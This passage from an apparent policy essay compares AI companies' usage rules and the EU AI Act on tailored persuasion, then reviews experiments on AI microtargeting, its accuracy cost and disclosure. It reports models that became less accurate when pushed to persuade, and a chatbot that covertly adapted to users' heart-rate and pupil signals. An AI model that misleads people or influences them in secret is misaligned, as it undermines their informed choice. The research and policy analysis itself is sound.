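Users may not use AI to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or personalized ads, to run a chatbot that talks to voters, or to decide which voter should get which message. The ban covers individualized or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It applies to every user, including campaign volunteers with private accounts.

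None of the four tests covers scale. A truthful, non-exploitative email to party members who signed up for it would pass all four, but OpenAI still doesn't want its models to mass-produce it. Its reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI, which makes the restriction sound temporary. A thousand acceptable messages can add up to something unacceptable, as they did for Olive Cooke. The restriction also deals with this problem, which no test of single messages can solve.

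The help article doesn't specify how many messages count as "scaled". A single letter to John might not, but the Model Spec covers it because it targets him. Together, the two documents restrict targeted political messages even in small numbers and untargeted ones in large numbers, which leaves roughly the work of a speechwriter or policy researcher.

The help article and the Model Spec don't fit together perfectly. The help article allows ChatGPT to help a candidate with a speech that a person will deliver, with no exception for a speech to farmers or evangelicals, but the Model Spec forbids political persuasion aimed at a demographic group. A campaign can also have ChatGPT summarize polling on what worries young men, then write the targeted message without ChatGPT's help. That keeps a person involved and limits the number of versions, but the targeting is the same.

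### Vulnerability, profiling and advertisements

Outside politics, OpenAI's customers face mostly general rules. They may not use its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit people's vulnerabilities. These rules apply to charities, armies and shops as well as political campaigns, but they don't define manipulation or give examples of acceptable persuasion.

OpenAI's privacy rules are more specific. Customers may not profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. A further rule bans evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes", with no exception for people who consent. Read literally, it could bar anyone from asking ChatGPT to sort a mailing list into people who value loyalty and people who value fairness. OpenAI may have meant only social scoring and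 similar practices, but the wording is broad enough to rule out much ordinary marketing.

OpenAI is stricter about the ads it shows inside ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026) exclude political ads and all ads from government bodies, even public service announcements. OpenAI also doesn't place ads in conversations that centre on someone's serious vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, housing instability or serious financial hardship, though a passing reference to one of these doesn't necessarily rule out an ad.

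This test judges vulnerability by a person's circumstances rather than by a list of protected groups. It would cover the divorced 45-year-old from earlier during the bad week but not a year later. OpenAI can apply it because, unlike in the drafting case, it sees what the person has typed and controls whether an ad appears.

### Anthropic's narrower political ban

Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy* (2024) had a much broader rule on politics. It forbade customers to lobby or to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position". On a strict reading, people couldn't use Claude to write to a newspaper in favour of a cycle lane.

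Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced this rule in September 2025, after users complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibit deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. One clause prohibits "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Another prohibits automated mass messages to voters or officials that conceal their artificial origin.

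Anthropic's policy would therefore allow a truthful, openly AI-written email to every voter in a town, but OpenAI's would not. The two policies are closer on targeting individuals. They may differ again on targeting groups, because Anthropic's clause refers to individual profiles or data, and a leaflet for pensioners in general requires neither.

In a 2026 summary of its election rules, Anthropic lists bans on deceptive campaigns, fake digital content, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting. Because the summary focuses on deception and fraud, someone who read only that might not realise that truthful targeting can also break the rules.

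Anthropic also restricts how a sender learns about the target. In its guidance on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, Anthropic forbids using them to compile profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances". Recently losing a job is a personal circumstance, so a charity that sent an agent to search social media for people who had just lost theirs would break this rule even before writing to them.

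### What Claude may say and what it may help others say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers manipulation more fully than any of the usage policies. When Claude tries to change someone's mind, it may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may also appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also suggests that Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if that person would be upset to find out.

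This resembles Noggle's idea that an emotion should suit the situation, combined with Bok's publicity test. It would rule out the recruiter's fear message, but it doesn't apply when Claude drafts a message for a user. In that case, Claude weighs the possible harm instead.

Consent is one factor in that weighing, but when a user asks Claude to draft a message to someone else, only the recipient's consent could reduce the moral weight of harm to the recipient. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic advises Claude to lean towards respecting people's autonomy when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves. That advice doesn't cover a recruiter who asks for a text to a 19-year-old, because the 19-year-old will be the one who serves.

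The constitution also protects users more firmly than people outside the conversation. A business that builds a sales agent on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate the agent's users against their interests, for example through false urgency. But if a salesperson asks Claude to write an email with a made-up deadline, Claude has to consider how likely and how serious the harm to the recipient is. Claude may still refuse, but the recipient's protection depends on that estimate, which would not be true for a customer chatting with Claude directly.

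### Google and Meta

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans fraud, deceptive impersonation, help for violent extremism, and deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The policy has no separate rule on political campaigning or targeting, so it seems to allow a truthful letter tailored to one voter, provided the sender didn't violate anyone's privacy to write it.

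Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 similarly forbids intentional deception and support for terrorism, but not tailored campaigning. People can download Llama 4 and run it on their own computers, where Meta cannot see their requests. A rule that depends on noticing suspicious patterns, such as OpenAI's criterion of scale, would therefore be of little use to Meta.

### Exceptions for governments

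In its 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to sign contracts with certain governmental customers that adapt its restrictions to their "public mission and legal authorities", if it judged that the contract and other safeguards would limit the harm enough. Its published example allows foreign intelligence analysis but keeps the ban on disinformation campaigns. Other contracts could have different terms.

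OpenAI must approve any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. It can also exempt chosen partners from other restrictions case by case. Its principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. They do not categorically exclude intelligence or offensive military operations.

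They contain no rule on persuasion or influence operations. They don't explicitly forbid a government from sending tailored messages to voters abroad, although OpenAI might well refuse to help under its general bans on manipulation and election interference. One form of surveillance they list as unacceptable is fairly close to tailoring: inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people in the government's own country and using these traits to disadvantage them.

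This is the most explicit sender test in any of the companies' rules. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, but being an ally isn't enough, because it also considers democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the legal framework. These criteria mostly concern accountability, which is a better basis for a sender test than whether the company likes the customer's cause. OpenAI can judge a few dozen governments that sign contracts with it this way, but it could hardly do the same for everyone with a ChatGPT account.

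Meta's Llama policy bans military uses, but in November 2024 the company announced an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Neither the ban nor the exception deals specifically with recruitment. The ban is part of a list of activities that risk death or injury, and a text inviting someone to a recruiting office doesn't directly risk either.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

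A company can change its usage policy whenever it likes, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding on those who supply or professionally use AI systems in the EU. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and two of them concern persuasion.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
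- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably rely on them. The Commission gives personalized manipulation as an example of a manipulative technique, in which a system uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages and influences their choices to the point of significant harm, so tailoring alone is not enough to fall under the bans.

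The Commission thinks that a system could count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human planned the manipulation, for example if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training. Klenk's website owner could similarly mislead customers without meaning to. The second condition refers to aim *or* effect, which avoids the difficulty of proving what a company or a model intended.

Ordinary influence doesn't count as distortion. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is transparent and leaves people able to judge the information and choose freely. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising that complies with the law isn't in itself banned.

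Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the victims are. The Commission also counts harm that builds up over time. Few single messages would meet this standard, but a chatbot that tried to persuade the same person for months might.

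Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", whatever technique they use, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system could violate it with a truthful message. Anthropic's 2024 policy used similar wording, banning deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people due to "their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation".

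The Commission reads that last phrase as mainly covering lasting conditions, such as extreme poverty, but accepts that temporary ones, including unemployment, may count. Loneliness and grievances don't count, because anybody can have them, although exploiting them could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). This matters for the 19-year-old because extremist recruiters often look for people who are lonely or have grievances.

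Neither clause has a general exception for consent. The preamble mentions explicit consent for medical treatment, where a therapist might legitimately use methods that would otherwise look manipulative. In other settings, consent can be evidence that the target understood what was happening, but it isn't a defence on its own.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't become such a system when a recruiter uses it. The Act also places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, such as the nephew writing to his uncle. It is unclear how the bans apply to drafts, because they concern a system that "deploys" a technique or exploits a vulnerability, and a recruiter who edits and sends the text might be the one doing that.

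A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025. There has not yet been a well-known decision on either clause, so how they apply to ordinary recruiting or fundraising is still largely open to interpretation.

### How the rules use the four tests

| Rule | Content | Sender | Consent | Vulnerability | Other criterion |
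|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Model Spec on politics | No "manipulation", read very broadly | None | Not enough to permit tailoring | Not required | Aimed at a person or group |
| OpenAI: Model Spec on extremism | No praise, endorsement or aid | Depends on the cause | None | Discourage users at risk | None |
| OpenAI: usage policies | No manipulation or deceit | Approval for national security uses | Needed to profile private information | No exploitation | Scale, for campaigns |
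| OpenAI: ad policies | No misleading ads | No government advertisers | None | No ads in conversations about serious hardship | No political ads |
| Anthropic: usage policy since 2025 | No deception of voters | Separate terms for some governments | Not a defence for voter targeting | None in the political rules | Use of individual voter data |
| Anthropic: constitution, drafting case | Likely harm | Signs of harmful intent | One factor | One factor | Severity and reach |
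| Google: prohibited use policy | No deception | No help for violent extremism | Privacy rules only | No general rule | Exceptions for public benefit |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique | None | No general exception | Affects how serious the harm is | Significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | None | None | No general exception | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Significant harm |

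Every company in the table has some rule about content, and the rules rely least on consent. The last column lists criteria outside the four tests, such as the number of messages, the precision of the targeting and the size of the harm. Companies and lawmakers presumably like these criteria because they can assess them without deciding what counts as manipulation.

### The 19-year-old under these rules

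The rules are clearest for the political campaign, one of the four senders who want to write to the 19-year-old. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should refuse to write the message because it targets one person's political views, and should offer a general one instead. Anthropic's ban on personalized campaign targeting also suggests refusing. Google's policy appears to allow the message if it is truthful. The AI Act probably allows it too, because a vote or a few evenings of canvassing is not significant harm. However, the EU's separate regulation on political advertising would restrict a paid online version.

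If the extremist group admits what it is, none of these companies' assistants should help it. If it claims to be a community group for young people, the rules do little to help the assistant recognize it. OpenAI instructs its model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Such questions would burden honest users, and a recruiter would lie in response anyway.

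The political rules mostly don't apply to army recruiting, since enlisting isn't a political opinion. A recruiter might need OpenAI's approval if a recruiting text counts as a national security use, which is unclear. If it does, the recruiter would need approval even for an unobjectionable message.

Only the general clauses remain, and the loyalty message probably complies with them. The fear message is misleading, so a ban on manipulating or deceiving people ought to cover it, but an assistant could apply the ban only if it knew or suspected that most people in the target's position find work within months. The assistant can recognise the late-night message as exploiting a vulnerability only if the recruiter explains the timing.

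Article 5(1)(b) would probably not prohibit the late-night message either. Unemployment may count as a vulnerability, and agreeing tonight to something the recipient would have refused next week looks like distorted behaviour. But the message is only a request to visit the recruiting office. To show significant harm, someone would have to argue that enlistment was a likely result and that it was harmful, and few governments with an army would accept that enlistment is harmful.

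The charity has the most freedom, as long as it stays away from politics. It can ask for a warm appeal to someone who values loyalty, and the only limits are that the appeal mustn't deceive, manipulate or exploit. The assistant has to judge whether asking someone who has just lost a wage for a monthly donation counts as exploitation. If the charity adds a line blaming the council for closing the food bank and asks the 19-year-old to oppose the decision, the message becomes political persuasion aimed at an individual, and ChatGPT should refuse to tailor it. The donation request would still be acceptable on its own, even though it is the part that could leave the 19-year-old worse off.

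## Experiments on how much tailoring adds to persuasion

Several of the companies' rules, such as the Model Spec's ban on targeted political persuasion, treat targeting as a danger in itself. One possible reason is that tailoring makes a message much more persuasive, which researchers can test.

### Why the generic message matters

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to three groups. One gets a tailored message, another gets a generic message for the same position, and a control group gets nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The control group matters because people's answers drift a little even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

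The measured effect of tailoring depends heavily on which groups the researchers compare. In an invented example, an army tests one message about loyalty and another about college money, and half the audience cares more about each. A message that matches the reader's concern raises interest in enlisting by 8 points, and one that doesn't raises it by 6. Tailoring then seems to add 8 points compared with no message, or 2 points compared with a mismatched one. But an army that didn't tailor would send everyone the same message, which would match half of them and raise interest by 7 points on average, so tailoring really adds 1 point. Tailoring might add nothing compared with a better generic message that mentioned both loyalty and college money.

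Tailoring can help only if people differ in which messages persuade them. If the same argument works best on nearly everyone, the sender gains little by learning more about each reader.

### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three studies in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The studies involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The models argued for 707 positions from across the political spectrum. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

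The researchers let the models use personal information in some conversations, chosen at random, and withheld it in the others. They tried three methods:

- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on successful earlier conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the rating and explanation as well as nine other items, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
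- They used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be, to choose the best of at least 12 replies. In the tailored conversations, the reward model also saw the personal information.

Conversations without personal information changed people's attitudes by 8.5 percentage points. Adding it increased the change by 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). This average combines 11 estimates for different models and methods, which range from −0.20 to 0.94. Only four differ reliably from zero. The simplest method, adding people's own reasons to the instructions, had almost no effect in conversations about ten selected issues but added 0.62 points in conversations about nearly 700.

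However, the untailored conversations were still partly personal. If a participant mentioned that their mother had waited nine hours for an ambulance, the model could respond to that even without a file on them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of adding the file to whatever people reveal as they talk. This estimate applies better to the speaking case than to the drafting case, where the target never replies and advance information might matter more.

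Other changes to the model or its instructions usually made a bigger difference.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | +0.43 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Telling it to appeal to the audience's moral values, compared with a basic prompt | −0.78 |
| Using a reward model with open models | +2.32 |
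| Using a reward model with commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | +1.59 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the 3.50 points to post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Post-training with the reward model added only 0.63 points for commercial models, which is close to the gain from tailoring.

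The result for moral values is especially relevant to the recruiter's loyalty message, which uses the same technique. Models that tried to match their audience's values were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such strategies may work better for human persuaders, for instance because people see AI as less empathetic.

Across the different prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 more points of attitude change. The effect of personal information was therefore about as large as the difference associated with one or two more claims.

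### The cost in accuracy

Many of those extra facts were wrong. Another model checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its overall share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. With open models, the reward model reduced the share by about 2 points.

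The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, the researchers told a large open model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. The false claims may appear because a model that produces as many relevant facts as it can runs out of true ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personal information. The best combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. These combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

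### What 0.43 points would mean for a million people

The basic prompt moved people by 8.34 points, so a gain of 0.43 points is an increase of about 5%. The prompt to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more than the basic prompt.

A gain of 0.43 points is a change in average agreement. If the average would be 58 after an untailored conversation, it would be 58.43 after a tailored one. The gain would be the same whether everyone moved by 0.43 points or one person in a hundred moved by 43 points, so it doesn't mean that tailoring converts 0.43% of people.

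Suppose a campaign could have such conversations with a million people. The number who would switch from disagreeing to agreeing depends on how many start just below the middle of the scale. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved by the same amount, the basic conversation would switch about 83,000 people, and tailoring would switch another 4,300, which could decide a close election.

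But real opinions aren't spread evenly, and someone who rates a policy at 51 instead of 49 may not vote any differently. The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept only 36% to 42% of the original change. And the campaign would have to get a million people to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. Participants in the experiment could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, so they evidently found the conversations interesting enough to continue, but they had already signed up for a study.

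### The 81.2% figure from debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. Its 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent had information about the participant's social and demographic background. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

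The 81.2% figure comes from comparing debates in which GPT-4 had personal information with debates between two humans in which neither did. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* calls the latter the "baseline human-human condition". The figure therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal information. Measuring the effect of tailoring alone would require comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

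Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, mention the human comparison in their introduction, but their sample-size calculation treats the figure as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion "with personalization". This credits tailoring with the whole difference and confuses odds with probability. An 81.2% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to about 64%, not 91%. The 64% matches another often-quoted result from the original study, that GPT-4 with personal information won 64.4% of the debates in which one side was more persuasive.

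The study still gives some evidence that tailoring helped. According to PsyPost, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than humans when it lacked personal information, and humans gained little from having such information. But the difference between a statistically significant result and a non-significant one can be small. The study averaged only 75 participants in each of its 12 conditions, too few to measure a small effect of tailoring precisely. The true effect may well have been larger than 0.43 points, but we can't infer its size from the 81.2% figure.

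### Tailored texts, from 2024 to 2026

The debate about AI and microtargeting began with studies of written messages. In four studies with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that political ads were more persuasive when they suited the reader's personality. But in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found no reliable advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to people's demographic and political characteristics. These studies used GPT-4 and older models, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but later results have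 been just as mixed.

The charity experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* measured real donations. Americans read six short social media posts for six cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. People and GPT-4.5 had written posts for 24 types of reader defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity, such as older, religious, right-wing men.

In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%. That is nearly a quarter more, but the difference is about a quarter of a cent. The new human writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves and competed for prizes, which might have improved their tailoring. But GPT-4.5's posts were the same as before, and the benefit of tailoring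 didn't differ reliably between its posts and the human ones. The difference between the two experiments' results could therefore be due to chance.

The design also makes the gain hard to apply to ordinary fundraising. The six charities were competing for the same 10 cents, so a tailored post could succeed by drawing money from the other five without making anyone more generous.

Posts tailored to the wrong type of reader did badly in the first experiment. In the second, they raised about as much as generic posts (11.0%), but people found GPT-4.5's mismatched posts less persuasive. These mismatches were extreme. An older, religious, right-wing man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. Real senders are more likely to get one or two traits wrong, which may do less damage.

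*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic political comments on Reddit with Llama 2, an older open model. Some gave the model the preceding messages, ten of the user's earlier posts, or a summary of the user's interests and writing style. Crowdworkers found replies more persuasive when the model had simply received the conversation and the user's earlier posts. Several more elaborate methods made the replies worse.

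These ratings show what onlookers thought, not whether the replies changed how the toxic commenters behaved. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that did look at behaviour. Replies that a language model had adapted to the hateful post could make users more toxic, while generic warnings reduced the number of hateful posts users wrote afterwards.

Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. A small open model did better after training on persuasive arguments than before. All of the models tailored their texts, so the experiment didn't measure what tailoring added.

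### Newer models and a meta-analysis

Generic persuasion by AI is already effective. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported making illegal immigrants eligible for cheaper tuition at state colleges by about 20 percentage points. A video of 30 to 60 seconds with a human advocate raised it by 13 or 14 points. The chatbots also did better than a campaign ad on the minimum wage that the researchers had tested in an earlier study. A conversation takes longer than a short video, so these results compare two forms of campaigning as much as they compare humans and AI.

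The models in these experiments had no profile of the person they were talking to, so a campaign would still have a more persuasive tool than its usual ads under a ban on tailoring. The models of late 2026 may be even more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to rely on information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In their first experiment, the same instruction Hackenburg and colleagues used made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's persuasiveness and made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore work poorly with another.

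Meta-analyses can't yet resolve the disagreement about tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the two were almost equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations, but the results varied widely between studies. Only one of the seven, by Salvi and colleagues, involved tailoring, so the average provides almost no evidence about whether knowing the target helps.

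### Why the results differ

| Study | What the persuader knew | Format | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, often with demographic and political facts | Conversation | Same kind of model without the information | Gain of 0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Social and demographic facts | Debate | Human without the information | Odds 81.2% higher, but not from tailoring alone |
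| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Short posts | Generic posts | No gain in one experiment, 13.7% against 11.1% of the bonus in the other |
| Cima and colleagues | Conversation and earlier comments | Written replies | Reply based only on the toxic comment | Better ratings for some methods, worse for others |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Individual profiles | Texts | Neutral text | No effect for GPT-4 |

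The results may differ because of the kind of information used for tailoring. Someone's age is little help in predicting which argument for a carbon tax they will accept. Their own explanation of their view is much more informative, but even that didn't reliably help the models in the largest experiment. Religious belief may matter more in an appeal for charity, because a writer can connect it directly with a duty to give.

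Tailoring has less room to improve on a generic message that is already strong. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which tailoring added only modestly to a well-crafted generic message. In the paper's own experiments, people liked AI-written and human-written ads about equally when both suited the reader's personality. When the ads instead used general techniques such as appeals to authority, 59.1% preferred the AI's. This suggests that these models may be better at general persuasive writing than at tailoring, although the two experiments used different ads.

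The format probably has a large effect on persuasion. Conversations with GPT-4o were about 3 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, roughly seven times the gain from tailoring. This may be partly because the model can adapt to what people say during a conversation. If so, some of the gain from conversation in the largest experiment is due to tailoring.

Studies also measure different outcomes, and a message that changes one may not change another. In the second charity experiment, tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, but readers did not rate them as significantly more persuasive. In the chatbot experiments in *Sensed but Not Told*, by contrast, emotional language and a more noticeable personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated. A sender who chose messages by their ratings could therefore pick less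 effective ones.

### What follows for a ban on targeting

Suppose a campaign worker asks an AI assistant for a letter to John that appeals to his loyalty, and also for the most convincing possible script for the general public, with as many facts as will fit. A ban on targeting would stop only the letter. In the largest experiment, however, asking models for facts and evidence increased persuasion about five times as much as using personal information did, and it made several of the models less accurate. If the worry is that voters will be misled, the script deserves at least as much attention as the letter.

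This favours the content test. An assistant can check the facts in both the letter and the script, and decline to add statistics it can't support. But checking individual claims would miss the recruiter's fear message, which misleads only by what it omits. The experiments counted false claims, not misleading omissions.

A rule about which requests an AI assistant should accept can't cover everything that makes AI persuasive. Adding a reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT's rules don't apply to someone who does this on their own computer.

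A ban on targeting may still be worth having even if targeting changes few votes, because giving different groups of voters conflicting impressions is deceptive and using their private data without permission is wrong. The small effects also mean that honest campaigns would probably lose little by sending everyone the same well-written message.

Supporters of a ban can also reply that the experiments tested the wrong kind of information. Most participants were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for money, and the models were typically given their age, politics and opinion on one issue. That information didn't include whether someone had lost a job that afternoon or which friend's opinion mattered most to them. An assistant that has talked to a person every day for a year might have access to both facts. Researchers have begun to study persuasion that adapts to hidden bodily signals,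 but experiments that use a single conversation about public policy can't measure what an assistant could do with intimate knowledge over months.

This is a good reason not to treat 0.43 points as an upper limit, but it isn't evidence that intimate tailoring is powerful. More information could also lead to more mistakes, as it did in some of the Reddit replies. The experiments also varied the information the models had and the messages they wrote, but not when the messages arrived, so they don't measure how much more effective the recruiter's late-night message is than the same words a week later.

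## Experiments and surveys on disclosure, consent and public acceptance

A consent test would protect people better if knowing that a message was tailored helped them resist it. If the message works just as well when the tailoring is disclosed, people are better informed but not much better defended. Researchers have tried several kinds of disclosure, and their results depend on what they told people and whether they then asked for opinions of the message or of the issue.

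### A chatbot that could read heart rate and pupil size

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei and colleagues asked 24 people to put on a virtual-reality headset and argue with a chatbot about everyday topics such as education and the cost of living. The chatbot (GPT-4 Turbo, an older model) always took the opposite side. In two of each person's four conversations, the researchers passed the person's heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

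Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Afterwards the ratings fell, and the difference shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated their own opinions before and after each conversation. They moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of the conversations with signals (25 of 47) and 26% of those without (12 of 46). These percentages combine conversations from before and after the disclosure, so they don't show whether secrecy made a difference. Once people knew about the sensing, they apparently thought less of the chatbot's arguments, but the researchers found no sign that their opinions moved less.

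The fixed order makes the effect of disclosure hard to interpret. Participants couldn't forget what they had been told, so the informed conversations always came last. By then they had argued with the chatbot twice and may have been tired of it or less impressed. Researchers would have to inform a random half of the participants at the start and the other half at the end to separate these effects from the effect of disclosure.

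The sample is also very small. The gap between 53% and 26% is a difference of 13 conversations, and the researchers' estimate of how much the signals raised the odds of movement ranges from 1.5 times to 6.8 times. The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. It asked fewer questions and made more flat statements when it had the signals, and that style might have worked just as well if the heart rate data had come from someone else.

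Disclosing the sensing didn't make its use clear, either. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

### Warnings on targeted political ads

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a warning makes political ads matched to a reader's personality less persuasive. They chose people who scored high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas. Each person read the text of 15 real political ads from Facebook, ten that matched their personality and five that didn't. Five of the matched ads came with a pop-up that the reader had to close, warning that the ad was probably microtargeted.

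| Average rating (1 to 5) | Not targeted | Targeted, no warning | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second experiment (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third experiment (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Readers who were warned still preferred the ads that suited them. The warning's effect was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the third experiment, and Carrella and colleagues consider that effect too small to matter.

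That last conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The researchers treated any effect below 0.126 points as practically zero, but targeting added only 0.15 to 0.21 points. A warning could therefore remove more than half of the advantage and still count as having no practical effect. In the third experiment, it seems to have removed about two fifths. Although the experiments are good evidence that this warning doesn't eliminate the advantage of targeting, they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce it.

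The ratings also measure how far readers agreed with statements such as "Overall, I like this ad", which doesn't show whether the ads changed their political views or votes. The warning might have raised some ratings, since it told readers that the ad was well suited to them. And participants knew that their personality scores came from a survey they had filled in, which people tend to mind less than being tracked.

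In the experiments reported in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), completing a short personality questionnaire improved people's ability to identify ads aimed at them by up to 26 percentage points. The experiments didn't test whether this helped people resist the ads. In a dissertation on political advertising, Jansen found that people who were aware of the targeting resisted the message more, and that this was associated with a lower opinion of the politician. But in another of Jansen's studies, a disclosure that helped people recognise a targeted ad led them to see more benefits in targeting and didn't make them worry more about privacy.

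### Disclosing the AI and disclosing its aim

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This is probably the easiest disclosure to require, but it seems to have very little effect on how persuasive a chatbot is.

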